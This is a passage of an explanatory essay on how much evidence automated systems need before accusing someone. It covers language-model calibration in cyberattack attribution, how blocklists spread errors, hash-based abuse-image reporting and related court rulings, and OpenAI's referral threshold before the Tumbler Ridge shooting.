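Acting on overconfident attributions can do more harm than staying silent. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as missing a culprit, the cost rule allows the operator to accuse anyone who is at least 90% likely to be guilty. The operator would publish all 100 accusations in the bottom row, of which 30 are false. If each missed culprit counts as one unit of harm, the false accusations cause 270 units, while staying silent would have caused 70.

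Mezzi and colleagues measured the calibration of GPT-4o, the only model they tested that reported a probability for each piece of its answer. For group names in reports, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16, which rose to 0.25 after further training. For the country a group came from, its ECE was 0.19, which doubled to 0.38 when the prompt included worked examples. An operator could easily make either change to try to improve the system.

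These figures come from multiplying the probabilities of the word fragments in an answer, which is an imperfect measure of a model's confidence in an attribution. For example, a model might split its probability between "APT28" and "Fancy Bear", two names for the same group. The figure for each name would then be lower than the model's confidence that the group carried out the attack.

Qian asked models how sure they were, and this worked much worse. The ECE ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 across the models, including GPT-6.1-Sol. The two cheaper models stated a confidence between 80% and 100% for at least 97% of their answers. Strict scoring accounts for some of the gap, but Qian found that the models were still overconfident under a more generous interpretation.

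Asking the same question five times and counting how often an answer recurred gave a better estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct. On the larger part of the collection, this reduced the cheaper models' ECE for group names from 0.53 and 0.65 to about 0.26 and 0.25. But a model can repeat a wrong answer. When Qian simulated a human review that started with the most consistent group names, 11 of the first 13 were wrong.

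### Unfamiliar suspects

Good average calibration can hide poor calibration in the cases where it matters most. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attributions and assigns 90% confidence to each. It is right in 874 of the 950 that name famous groups (92%) and 26 of the 50 that name obscure ones (52%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because it is right 900 times out of 1,000, yet almost half of its accusations against obscure groups are false.

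Models are likely to have this problem because their training data covers some suspects much more than others. Mezzi and colleagues used only groups in MITRE's catalogue, and reports old enough that the models' training data could have covered them. The answer to every AthenaBench question is a known group. Neither test measures how a model responds when the attacker is new, or when the suspect is a small company that has done nothing wrong.

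The operator should therefore calculate calibration separately for suspects with little published history. There may be few such cases, which would make the result uncertain. With only ten accusations at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated system would get three or more wrong about 7% of the time. This is a good reason to group obscure suspects into one larger category and require stronger evidence before accusing them until the results are clearer.

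### What an operator should have to show

Before a system's confidence can justify an accusation, its operator should test it on cases that independent evidence later settled. A seized server or a confession might identify the attacker, and a retraction might clear someone who was wrongly accused. The system should see only the evidence available at the time. Old cases such as Olympic Destroyer make poor tests because the model's training data probably includes the answer. The operator would do better to record every judgement as the system makes it, including unpublished ones, and score each when the answer emerges. The operator also has to exclude confirmations that merely repeat the system's own accusation.

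Error rates need to be broken down by type of accusation. A good record on "this domain belongs to the attackers" does not justify publishing "this company carried out the attack". Tests already show that accuracy varies by task. In Mezzi and colleagues' study, the same models were right about 88% of groups but only about 74% of campaigns. A single accuracy figure would hide a few ruinous mistakes about people among thousands of easy verdicts on files.

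A system that abstains may miss real attackers, so an operator should also measure coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives an answer. DeepSeek's model was right about 32% of the group names it produced in Qian's test. When Qian kept the 30% of answers that the model repeated most consistently, precision rose only to 50%. An operator who advertises 95% precision should say how many cases the system left unanswered to achieve it, and how many of those involved real attackers.

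Test results also go out of date. Qian found that confidence thresholds chosen for one collection of reports didn't carry over reliably to a newer one. Seemingly trivial changes can matter too. Berriche and colleagues found that one general security benchmark instructed models to stop writing at the first line break. Qwen3.6 scored zero because it reached a line break before giving any answer, but scored 86% without the instruction. An operator should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its sources change, and stop automatic accusations until the new results are in.

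Finally, the system should cite evidence for every link in its argument. Meng and colleagues recommend requiring a model to give a quotation for each actor or tool it names and to state the relationship that the quotation supports. They also recommend rejecting any link based only on two names appearing together. This rule would have excluded Koi's inference about MeetingTV's domain.

Someone still has to check the citations. By Qian's strict text-matching test, the passages behind GPT-6.1-Sol's answers contained the evidence the model claimed only about 40% of the time. Some of those failures were harmless, because the model used a technique's official name where the report described it in ordinary words. Even an exact quotation shows only that a source made a claim. Reviewers should also be able to trace the claim to the file, log or account record the source relied on, so that they can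 tell whether several reports rely on the same piece of evidence.

### Who has the answer key?

All of these tests need cases where the real attacker is known, and there are very few. Attackers rarely confess, governments often keep their best evidence secret, and criminal charges can name suspects who never face trial. The settled cases are also unusual, because they tend to involve careless attackers or incidents serious enough to attract a long investigation. A system that is well calibrated on those cases might be badly calibrated on others.

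Researchers mostly work around this by treating published reports as correct. Alam and colleagues took AthenaBench's answers from security companies and blogs, so a high score means that a model's answers match theirs. A test built this way in January 2026 could have rewarded a model for calling MeetingTV a front for Chinese criminals and penalized a model that abstained.

Answer keys can be wrong on simpler questions too. Berriche and colleagues searched eight security benchmarks for questions where at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. An automated checker examined 998 of these questions and judged the official answer wrong in 238. The overall error rate is probably much lower, because these were the most suspicious questions, and most of them had nothing to do with attribution. But the checker could consult official sources for many of them,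 whereas no official register records who carried out each cyberattack.

Innocence is often easier to establish than guilt, so an operator can test how often a system makes false accusations. The operator collects or invents ordinary small companies whose domains appear in malware for harmless reasons, then counts how often the system labels them malicious. Famous companies such as Zoom are unsuitable because models have already learned that they are legitimate. If the system labels none of 300 suitable companies malicious, the operator can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate on similar companies is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 companies, again with no false accusations. The operator can run this test before the system has named anybody, but it can't show that the system catches real attackers or that its accusations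 are usually true.

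## What happens once a name is on a blocklist?

Even a system that does well in such tests will make some false accusations, and other companies may act on them without seeing the evidence. Suppose a threat intelligence company wrongly puts Harrow Freight's domain on its list of attack sites. An aggregator, which sells a combined feed of many such lists, copies the entry. A firewall maker buys the feed and adds the domain to its product, and an internet provider that uses the product stops its customers from reaching Harrow Freight's website. Even if the threat intelligence company then deletes its entry, the copies can remain in use. Harrow Freight has to find each one and persuade its holder to remove it.

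Network operators often act on a blocklist entry without reviewing it. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators for *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), and 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. Only 35% said they fed the lists into a threat intelligence system, where an entry could be weighed against other evidence.

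### How a correction gets lost

Whether a deletion reaches other copies of a blocklist depends partly on the type of feed. Li, Dunn and colleagues distinguish snapshot feeds from event feeds in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. A snapshot feed supplies the whole current list, so an importer that replaces its old copy each time will drop a deleted entry. An event feed supplies only new entries, and each importer decides how long to keep them, so deleting an entry at the source doesn't remove it from the copies importers already hold.

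Li and colleagues warn that aggregation can lose the record of where data came from and how it was collected. One paid platform they studied combined data from more than a hundred sources. An importer that doesn't know an entry came from Koi can't tell that Koi's correction applies to it.

Public bodies pass on findings too. The UAE Cyber Security Council circulated Koi's account of DarkSpectre in an advisory with a file of indicators. It told recipients to block known malicious domains and forward the advisory to their subsidiaries and partners. It also marked the advisory "TLP: WHITE", the older name for the Traffic Light Protocol's clear level, which meant that anyone could have it and nobody could compile a full list of recipients. Axios reports that MeetingTV asked Koi to contact the other vendors that had labelled its domains malicious. Even a publisher that agrees to such a request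 can reach only the importers it knows about.

*A different cup of TI?*, a study of commercial threat intelligence, compared two vendors' paid feeds and found that the few indicators in both appeared in one feed about a month later than in the other, on average. If the slower vendor is copying, it may add an entry that the original publisher is about to withdraw or has already withdrawn.

### Twenty indicators and 8,579 domains

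Other companies also extend published lists. CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre* describes how WhoisXML API, which sells data about domains, followed up the 20 indicators in Koi's report. The 12 domains and three subdomains among them gave WhoisXML 15 domains to examine. With the help of an AI tool, it classed eight as legitimate and set them aside. Koi may not have been accusing the owners of those eight, since researchers often list legitimate services that attackers use. But software that imported the indicators and blocked every domain would have blocked all eight.

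WhoisXML then collected email addresses from the past registration records of the remaining seven domains and searched for other domains registered with the same addresses. It left out one address that seemed to belong to a domain trader. The others led to 8,579 more domains, of which three turned out to be malicious, so blocking them all would have been right for about one domain in 2,860. An email address can connect unrelated domains because a web designer may register sites for many clients or a domain may have changed hands since the registration.

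WhoisXML didn't call all 8,579 malicious, and it warned readers that some of the parties it identified as threats might prove harmless. The search is a reasonable way to find domains to investigate, but an automated system could wrongly treat "connected to DarkSpectre" as a finding. The article doesn't mention MeetingTV, but it contains similar reasoning. Six of the seven domains had current registration records, with dates from 2011 to 2024, and WhoisXML took the dates as a hint that DarkSpectre preferred old domains. Old dates would also be unsurprising if some of the domains had innocent owners.

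### How accurate are the lists?

Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses between December 2017 and July 2018 and found little overlap between them. For botnets, malware, software exploits and spam, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password-guessing attacks and 73% for scanning, in which a computer probes others for weaknesses. An importer that required a second source for each address would therefore discard most of the data.

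The feeds also missed most of what they were supposed to find. Li and colleagues compared the scanning feeds with a "telescope", a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whoever tries to contact them. Together, the feeds listed less than 2% of the scanners that the telescope recorded. An address's absence from a blocklist is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

Measuring false positives was harder because there is no complete record of which addresses are malicious. Li and colleagues looked for entries that were plainly mistakes or would cause serious disruption if blocked. They found addresses of popular websites in 21 of the 47 feeds. One feed listed GitHub, where programmers share code, and another listed Dropbox. A paid service's malware feed included 3,489 addresses belonging to large content delivery networks, which deliver many customers' websites from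 shared servers. That was about 1.6% of the addresses the feed added during the study.

These checks can catch mistaken listings only of famous names. A feed could have listed a thousand companies like Harrow Freight by mistake and still passed, so the results put an upper limit on the feeds' accuracy but don't show how accurate they were.

File lists had fewer obvious errors. The largest, from Facebook's sharing platform, had about 944,000 file fingerprints, of which roughly 1,100 matched known software. The known files in the feeds included ordinary programs such as versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. Li and colleagues suggest that malware may have injected itself into such running programs, and that users then blamed the programs.

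The data is old, and individual feeds can change quickly. One had grown more than a hundredfold since Li and colleagues first measured it in 2016. But the feeds overlapped about as little in the later period as in the earlier one. Customers may not put much pressure on vendors to improve. In the 14 interviews for *A different cup of TI?*, security professionals mostly judged paid feeds informally and cared more about saving analysts' time than about detecting more threats.

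### Neighbours and new tenants

A correct entry can also block innocent people, because many people may share an address. Ramanathan and colleagues describe a customer who had to solve a puzzle to prove they were human whenever they visited a site hosted by Cloudflare, a large content delivery network. Someone else using the same address was sending spam. Cloudflare advised the customer to get a new address, which can be expensive or impossible.

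Ramanathan and colleagues examined 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020 to see how often they included addresses that were shared or passed from one customer to another. They identified shared addresses by contacting users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and checking whether several answered from one address at the same time. They identified reassigned addresses from the records of measuring devices on customers' premises, using only devices whose address changed about once a day.

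About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one that changed hands daily. Of the 2.2 million addresses listed, about 29,700 were shared and 22,700 changed daily. The researchers found only two users for most of the shared addresses, and the most they found for any address was 78. Some entries lasted for all 44 days of the longer observation period. Both methods miss many cases. For example, a household that doesn't use BitTorrent would not be counted.

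Addresses that change users stayed on the blocklists for about three days on average. If an address gets a new user every day, most of the blocking falls on people who had nothing to do with the original offence.

Websites share IP addresses too. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that fewer than 10% of the addresses on several security blocklists hosted more than 100 domains, and concluded that the lists caused minimal collateral damage. This suggests that a typical entry does little harm, but the total damage depends mostly on the few addresses that host thousands of sites, and blocking even a small number of those can cause serious disruption.

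### Cut off by someone else's block

The worst measured cases come from campaigns against pirated football broadcasts. The owners of the blocked addresses are accused of piracy rather than hacking, but the blocks work the same way.

In December 2024 a Barcelona court told Spanish internet providers to block IP addresses linked to illegal streams of matches in LaLiga, Spain's top football league. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the results from January to June 2026. OONI, a non-profit that tracks internet censorship, counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of connections to it from a Spanish network failed while fewer than 1% failed from a server in Germany. It then looked up which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses.

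The blocks affected 554,507 domains at some point in those months. During many matches, blocking between four and 20 addresses affected over 400,000 domains at once. The affected sites included Amnesty International's Irish site, the Australian Senate and Goodreads. About 90% of the domains were behind Cloudflare, which can use one address for thousands of sites because each browser request specifies a site. Blocking the address stops requests to all of them. A single address belonging to the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592 domains.

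OONI probably missed some blocked addresses, since it relied on tests that volunteers happened to run. It also had to use later domain records to estimate the effect before May. The Next Web (2026) reported that the blocks hit more than 500,000 legitimate domains, but OONI's total includes some of the pirate sites LaLiga was trying to stop.

Italy's blocks affected fewer sites at once but lasted much longer. Its Piracy Shield platform lets copyright holders submit addresses and domains, which internet providers must block within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the regulator, AGCOM, assesses the request first. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, reports that in February 2024, weeks after the platform launched, it blocked a Cloudflare address and cut Italy off from more than 40,000 websites. In October a copyright holder submitted a domain that Google Drive and YouTube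 depended on. AGCOM lifted that block within hours, but the effects lasted into the next day because computers had stored the blocked result.

AGCOM doesn't publish its list, so Sommese and colleagues validated a leaked copy containing 10,918 addresses. In June 2025, 98.6% of them were still blocked. The researchers visited the affected sites and found 510 unrelated to streaming, including those of a car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant. Another 617 did involve streaming, so the blocks also affected some likely pirate sites that nobody had listed. Domains affected by blocks aimed at others stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

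The blocks also affected companies that later rented the same IP addresses. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address that Piracy Shield had listed months earlier. The block disrupted 325 domains for 16 days in May 2024. The company noticed the problem when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it asked for a different address without knowing that the old one was on a blocklist.

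In October 2025, Google's Safe Browsing service marked all the sites at immich.cloud, the domain of the open-source photo application Immich, as dangerous. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox showed visitors a red warning page. Google said some of the pages tried to trick users into revealing personal information or installing unwanted programs. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) reports that these pages were temporary test versions of the software, though the warning covered every other site on the domain too. Google explains that it compiles its lists with automatic algorithms and user feedback, supplies them to developers, and may sometimes misidentify a safe site.

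The Immich team asked for a review, explaining that the sites were its own, and Google cleared the domain a day or two later. But Google had not fixed whatever caused the flag, and it flagged the whole domain again as soon as the developers created another test version. The developers decided to move the test sites to a separate domain, and Rudra (2025), in *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous*, confirms that they had to leave their old addresses.

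### Making an entry easier to undo

Expiry dates would most help people who never discover that they are on a blocklist. Spain's blocks usually ended soon after each match. A small mistaken block that nobody removes can cause more lost access than a much larger one that ends quickly. Blocking 400,000 domains for two hours causes 800,000 hours of lost access, while blocking 510 sites for 320 days causes 3.9 million.

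How long an entry should stay on a blocklist depends on what it identifies. An address that changes hands daily should probably come off after about a day, while a server that attackers control may stay dangerous for years. In three of the malware feeds that Li and colleagues studied, more than 40% of the 2018 entries had also been listed in 2016, though some of these may have been out of date. A file's fingerprint needs no expiry date because the file never changes, but someone still has to remove the entry if the verdict was wrong.

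An entry's time limit should run from when someone last observed the malicious activity, not from when an importer receives the entry. Otherwise, each new copy restarts the limit. One feed reposted all its old entries at the end of each month, so an importer that counted 30 days from the latest delivery would keep renewing them.

Narrower entries would prevent many of the errors in Italy. Blocks on IP addresses caused 508 of the 510 current cases that Sommese and colleagues found, and blocks on domain names caused the other two. Blocking a domain name can still be too broad, as the Google Drive incident showed. Attackers can also evade narrow blocks more easily, especially if they can create new subdomains for free. One free service accounted for 4% of all the names that Piracy Shield had blocked. A sensible first step is to look up how many sites use an address before blocking it. The EU's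 intellectual property office, cited by OONI, advises excluding addresses known to be used for shared hosting and limiting blocks to the live event. The Spanish blocks were generally limited to live events but did not exclude shared addresses.

Graded labels let an importer respond less drastically to weaker evidence. ThreatFox, a public database of indicators, gives each entry a confidence level, the dates of the first and last sightings, and a separate field for whether the site is compromised. One entry in the *IOC Database* (2025) has 50% confidence and links to a scan readers can examine. Another, in the *IOC Database* (2026), has 100% confidence but shows no such link. An importer that looks only at the percentage would trust the second entry more, although a reviewer could check the first more easily.

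Grades are useful only if the importer's software acts on them. A firewall could block high-confidence entries and warn users about the rest. For spam, Ramanathan and colleagues recommend greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily refuses a message and accepts it if the sender tries again. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, so an innocent sender's message is delayed instead of blocked.

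Every copy should also keep the original publisher's name and the original entry's ID. The STIX format lets the creator of an entry mark it as revoked. An importer that kept the ID could then find and remove its copy automatically, which wouldn't be possible if it had rewritten the entry as its own finding. The revocation should stay in the feed after the entry is gone, because a vendor working from a month-old copy may otherwise add the entry again. The revocation should also give the reason for the removal. If Google's system had recorded that Immich owned its test sites, it could have considered this before flagging the next one.

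Finally, publishers and importers should commit to response times for removal requests. Since October 2024, the owner of an address or domain blocked by Piracy Shield has been able to ask AGCOM to remove the block. Removal can take up to five days, while providers have 30 minutes to impose a block. Owners also can't request removal if they don't know about the block, so Sommese and colleagues recommend publishing the list and notifying owners immediately.

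### The case for blocking first

Defenders have good reason to act before they are certain. Li and colleagues describe a "window of vulnerability", during which an organisation can't defend itself properly because it doesn't yet know what attackers are doing. Most scanning feeds already had a median delay of one to three days between when the telescope first detected an address and when the feed listed it. If every entry had to wait another day for review, some attackers would finish before anyone blocked them.

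Ramanathan and colleagues, who measured the harm to innocent users, still advise operators to block every listed address during a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic. The site may go down for everybody if its operator waits to separate innocent users' addresses from attackers'. Attackers also move to new addresses. Of 6,630 blocked streaming domains that Sommese and colleagues tracked in Italy, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that wasn't on the list.

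This is a strong argument for speed, but not for permanent or indiscriminate blocks. Checking how many sites share an address takes little time, and setting an expiry date doesn't delay the block. In an emergency, an operator can immediately block an address for a day and require new evidence to renew the block. If attackers move on quickly, an old entry does less to stop them and is more likely to affect whoever uses the address next.

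Attackers appeal too, and a scammer can take down a fraudulent page, pass a review and put the page back. Google warns site owners that requesting a review without fixing the problem will slow later reviews, which presumably discourages such requests. The warning also puts innocent owners in an awkward position if, like Immich, they have nothing to fix.

An appeal is therefore only weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a listed domain is 90% likely to be malicious, and 80% of innocent owners would appeal but only 40% of attackers would. An appeal would lower the probability to about 82%, which is still too high to remove the domain automatically. The reviewer should look at the evidence the owner provides. If Harrow Freight can produce server records showing when an intruder planted the malicious file and when its staff deleted it, the reviewer can check those records against the date of the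 original sighting and scan the site again.

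## How much evidence should a platform have before it reports or names a user?

Harrow Freight can defend itself because it knows about the accusation. When an online platform reports a user to the police, the user may not find out until officers arrive. Platforms also remove content, close accounts, and occasionally announce that a group of accounts belongs to a hidden campaign. The same automated flag can lead to any of these steps, but the platform makes a different claim with each one. When it removes a photograph, it has to be right about what the photograph shows. When it reports a user to the police, it implies that a particular person may have committed a crime, and when it announces a campaign, it tells the public who was behind the accounts.

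### A photograph for the doctor

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) is about Mark, a father in San Francisco who photographed an infection in his child's genital area for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child sexual abuse material. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Google reported Mark to the government without telling him, and its employees looked through all his family photographs. Google also reported a father in Houston over similar pictures. Police in both cities quickly cleared the men. Mark sent Google the police's finding that there was "no crime committed", but Google refused to restore his account.

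The software may have been right that the picture showed a naked child. The picture was innocent because of Mark's reason for taking it, which wasn't visible in the image. Google's employees looked at far more than the flagged photograph and still didn't clear him. Human review would have helped only if the reviewers had also looked for an innocent explanation, such as a doctor's appointment.

Google had reason not to ask Mark about the picture before reporting him, since a real abuser, once warned, might silence a child. That reason no longer applied after the police cleared him. A mistaken report can lead to an investigation that exposes the mistake, but Google's ban had no such check. Users in the European Union now have a legal right to contest a ban.

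Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). These totals don't show how many people Google wrongly accused. If one in 1,000 of the disabled accounts belonged to an innocent person, Google wrongly disabled more than 270 accounts that year. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, thought cases like Mark's might be more common than they appeared.

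### Known files and new ones

Platforms look for abuse images by matching uploads against files that people have already identified as abuse material, or by using a classifier, which estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. Mark's photograph was new, so it had no earlier copy to match.

Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, explains how Google's matching works. An employee looks at an image and decides it shows abuse. Software then computes the file's fingerprint, or hash, and stores it with a category for the type of abuse. If someone later uploads a file with the same hash, Google can report that person without anyone opening the new file.

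Exact matching is extremely reliable, because even a tiny change to a file gives it a different hash. Newsom cites estimates of the chance that two different files share a hash, ranging from less than one in a billion to about one in nine quintillion. But anyone can defeat an exact match by changing a single pixel. Some platforms therefore use image hashing, which can match pictures even after slight changes, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. The error rates for exact matching don't apply to image hashing, because it is designed to match files that aren't identical.

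Courts haven't always known which method they were assessing. In *Brillhart*, a police investigator testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody offered contrary evidence. Four months earlier, in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Judge Thacker had noted that Google described its system as finding "exact or very similar" images, but the court had no evidence of how often the system matched different pictures. A platform could avoid this confusion by stating its method and that method's error rate in each report.

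Even a perfect match repeats any mistake the first reviewer made. If an employee wrongly classifies a picture from a medical textbook as abuse, the system will flag everyone who uploads that file, and a thousand matches would rest on one person's judgement. Thacker found no evidence in the court record of how accurate Google's reviewers were either.

Classifiers are much more likely to make mistakes than exact matching systems. Suppose a platform scans a billion new photographs, of which 1,000 show abuse. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest will produce 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. An exact matching system that makes one mistake in a billion would wrongly flag about one photograph. A platform could reasonably report an exact match to a carefully reviewed file straight away. But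 when a classifier flags a picture, someone should examine the flag and the circumstances in which the user took or sent the picture before the platform reports anyone.

Platforms can't rely on matching alone, though. A picture of a child who is being abused now may never have circulated before, so a platform will probably find it only through a classifier or another person's complaint.

### Whose account is it?

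A platform can identify a file without knowing who uploaded it. In *Lowers*, Google's software matched 156 files in an online storage account that somebody had created, used once and abandoned within half an hour. Google reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that passes such reports to the police. An NCMEC employee thought the account's internet address was in Bedford County, Virginia, and sent the report there. The report sat in the sheriff's office for about six months before an investigator obtained the subscriber's details, which led to a house in the city of Chesapeake instead.

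A couple lived there with two children, aged 8 and 13. The police watched the house for four months, then searched it and found no abuse material on the ten devices they seized. The couple's 21-year-old son had recently moved out, and police later found abuse material on his devices in North Carolina. The files police had opened were abuse material, as Google's software had indicated, but that didn't show which member of the household was responsible.

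The evidence against Richard Brillhart was much more specific. The accounts that Google and Yahoo reported were linked to his phone number and date of birth, and one message contained a photograph he had taken of himself. He argued that he had been framed by his roommate, who had a previous conviction for possessing abuse material, but the jury convicted Brillhart. A roommate could easily learn his phone number and birth date, so the police also needed what they found on a memory card in Brillhart's bedroom, including more pictures of him and files that matched those sent from his email account.

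A platform's report should therefore keep its evidence about the file separate from its evidence about the person.

### What American law requires

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a platform must report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an "apparent violation" of the laws on child sexual abuse material. It may also report a violation that somebody seems to be planning. The law doesn't require platforms to search for abuse material, so a platform that doesn't search will have much less to report.

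The word "apparent" sets a low standard of evidence. Thacker interprets it to include images that seem to show abuse but may not. In its commentary *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen welcomes this reading and expects it to discourage efforts to narrow what platforms can report. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to cover sex trafficking and enticement of children, and raised the maximum fine for knowingly and wilfully failing to report from $300,000 to $1 million. The highest fines are for repeat violations by large platforms.

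A platform can be fined for failing to report, and the law protects it from most claims over honest mistakes, so it has good reason to report doubtful cases. The argument for a low bar is strong, because a missed report could leave a child with an abuser. The law also limits who can receive the information in a report, so an innocent user faces less exposure than someone on a public list. But the advantages of a low bar depend on somebody checking the report before treating the user as guilty.

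That is harder if nobody at the platform has looked at the file. The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media*, citing The Guardian, reports that NCMEC and American police need a warrant to open such files. Automated reports often lack the details needed to get a warrant, and the process can take days or weeks, during which evidence may disappear. NCMEC says Meta sends by far the most of these reports. A few minutes of review by a Meta employee could save investigators weeks and catch some of the classifier's mistakes.

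### Files that nobody has opened

American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged by a hash match. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Police can generally repeat a search that a company has already made, if they go no further. The courts have to decide whether a hash match by a computer means that the company has already searched the file.

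In *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) held that a match by Google's software did not entitle an investigator to open a user's email attachments without a warrant. The software had matched four attachments to known images of child sexual abuse, and Google reported them with a code for the child's approximate age and the type of abuse. No one at Google had opened them. The investigator did, then used detailed descriptions of the images to get warrants for the user's email account and home. Berzon compared Google's code to the label on a box of films, because the investigator had to look inside to learn what the images showed. The court threw out the conviction, although a California court had approved the same search.

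Google could have helped the investigator by explaining in a sentence or two how it had identified the files. Berzon agreed with the lower court that the investigator might have been able to get a warrant without opening the images if he had explained how Google's screening worked. His application left out both that explanation and the code.

Thacker reached the same conclusion about hash matches in *Lowers*. Google's staff had opened 31 of the 156 files and said which ones, but a detective opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The conviction stood because the evidence used to prosecute Lowers emerged months later, after he had agreed to interviews and searches. In *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet*, Wallentine advises officers that a hash match may help them get a warrant but doesn't replace one.

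In *Brillhart*, Newsom took the opposite view, that a hash isn't a label because it is computed from the same data as the image. An employee had already examined an identical file, and the officer who opened Brillhart's copy could be virtually certain of finding nothing else of significance. Federal appeals courts are now split three to three on this argument.

Newsom is right that an exact match can prove two files are identical. But the officer can't reconstruct the picture from the hash, so Berzon is also right to consider what the officer learns by looking. The reliability of the match matters more when a platform is deciding whether to report someone, while what the police see also matters when a court is deciding whether they have invaded someone's privacy.

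Even Newsom's ruling doesn't settle what police may do with a classifier's flag. Google's matching began with a person who had examined the image, and Newsom declined to say whether a search without any human involvement would count. When a classifier flags a new photograph, the flag doesn't rest on anyone's earlier examination of that image. In October 2026, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to decide the related question of whether accepting a platform's terms of service lets the government search a user's files without a warrant (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

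### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act sets a test for removing content. A platform must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including any required intent, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. Ofcom, the regulator, says in its guidance that this is a lower bar than the criminal standard of proof. The test is still fairly demanding, because a platform can't infer intent just because a post looks alarming.

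Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that haven't happened yet but that the service suspects are likely.

Reporting someone to the police can therefore require less evidence than taking down their post, even though the consequences may be more serious. This makes sense if the police investigate before acting, since they can often find out things that the platform can't, but less sense if they treat the platform's suspicion as proof.

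### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, DW reports. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then found no "credible and imminent planning", so the case didn't meet the company's threshold for a referral. According to The Decoder, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police. Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that some of them wanted to do so but management decided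 against it. The police confirmed to the Vancouver Sun, in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

The software had found the account and reviewers had read the user's messages, but OpenAI did not tell the police because the case did not meet its threshold for referral. By 26 February, OpenAI was saying it had changed its policy and would now refer such a case, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that a user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack before OpenAI considers a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess cases, and OpenAI has a direct contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. These changes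 are voluntary, and as of April Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

Imminence is better used as evidence than as the requirement it was under the old threshold. Someone who names a date is probably more likely to carry out an attack than someone who is fantasising or writing a story. But if a threat is credible, a distant date gives the police more time to prevent the attack. Someone planning an attack may also choose a target early and never tell a chatbot the date.

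OpenAI had a reason to be cautious. Edelson cites the company's statement to the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced. Such a visit can cause more serious harm, particularly to someone in a mental health crisis. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and miss its advice to get help.

Under the cost rule, the threshold for a referral could be very low. Suppose failing to prevent a mass shooting is 100,000 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless person's home, and a referral would prevent one planned shooting in ten. Failing to refer a real attacker is then 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral, so OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of carrying out an attack. Among users at that threshold, the police would visit about 10,000 harmless people for each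 real attacker.

The police couldn't treat that many referrals as urgent for long. If there were so many reports that a referral prevented only one planned shooting in 1,000, the threshold would rise to about 1%. A company choosing a threshold therefore has to know how many people it will refer and what the police can do with the reports. OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, but that doesn't show either, because it changed its policy after learning how that case ended. It could apply the new policy to conversations it flagged in earlier years and publish how many more it would have referred.

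The police might have had other reasons to take a referral seriously. Israel National News reports that officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's reviewers may not have known any of this. Together with what the user had told ChatGPT, that history might have justified another visit, though the earlier visits hadn't prevented the attack and another might not have either.

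A referral can report what a user wrote without claiming that the user will commit murder. OpenAI could have told the police what the user had written and when, and said that it had found no specific target or date. It could have been certain of all of this, however likely or unlikely it thought an attack was.

### Naming a hidden campaign

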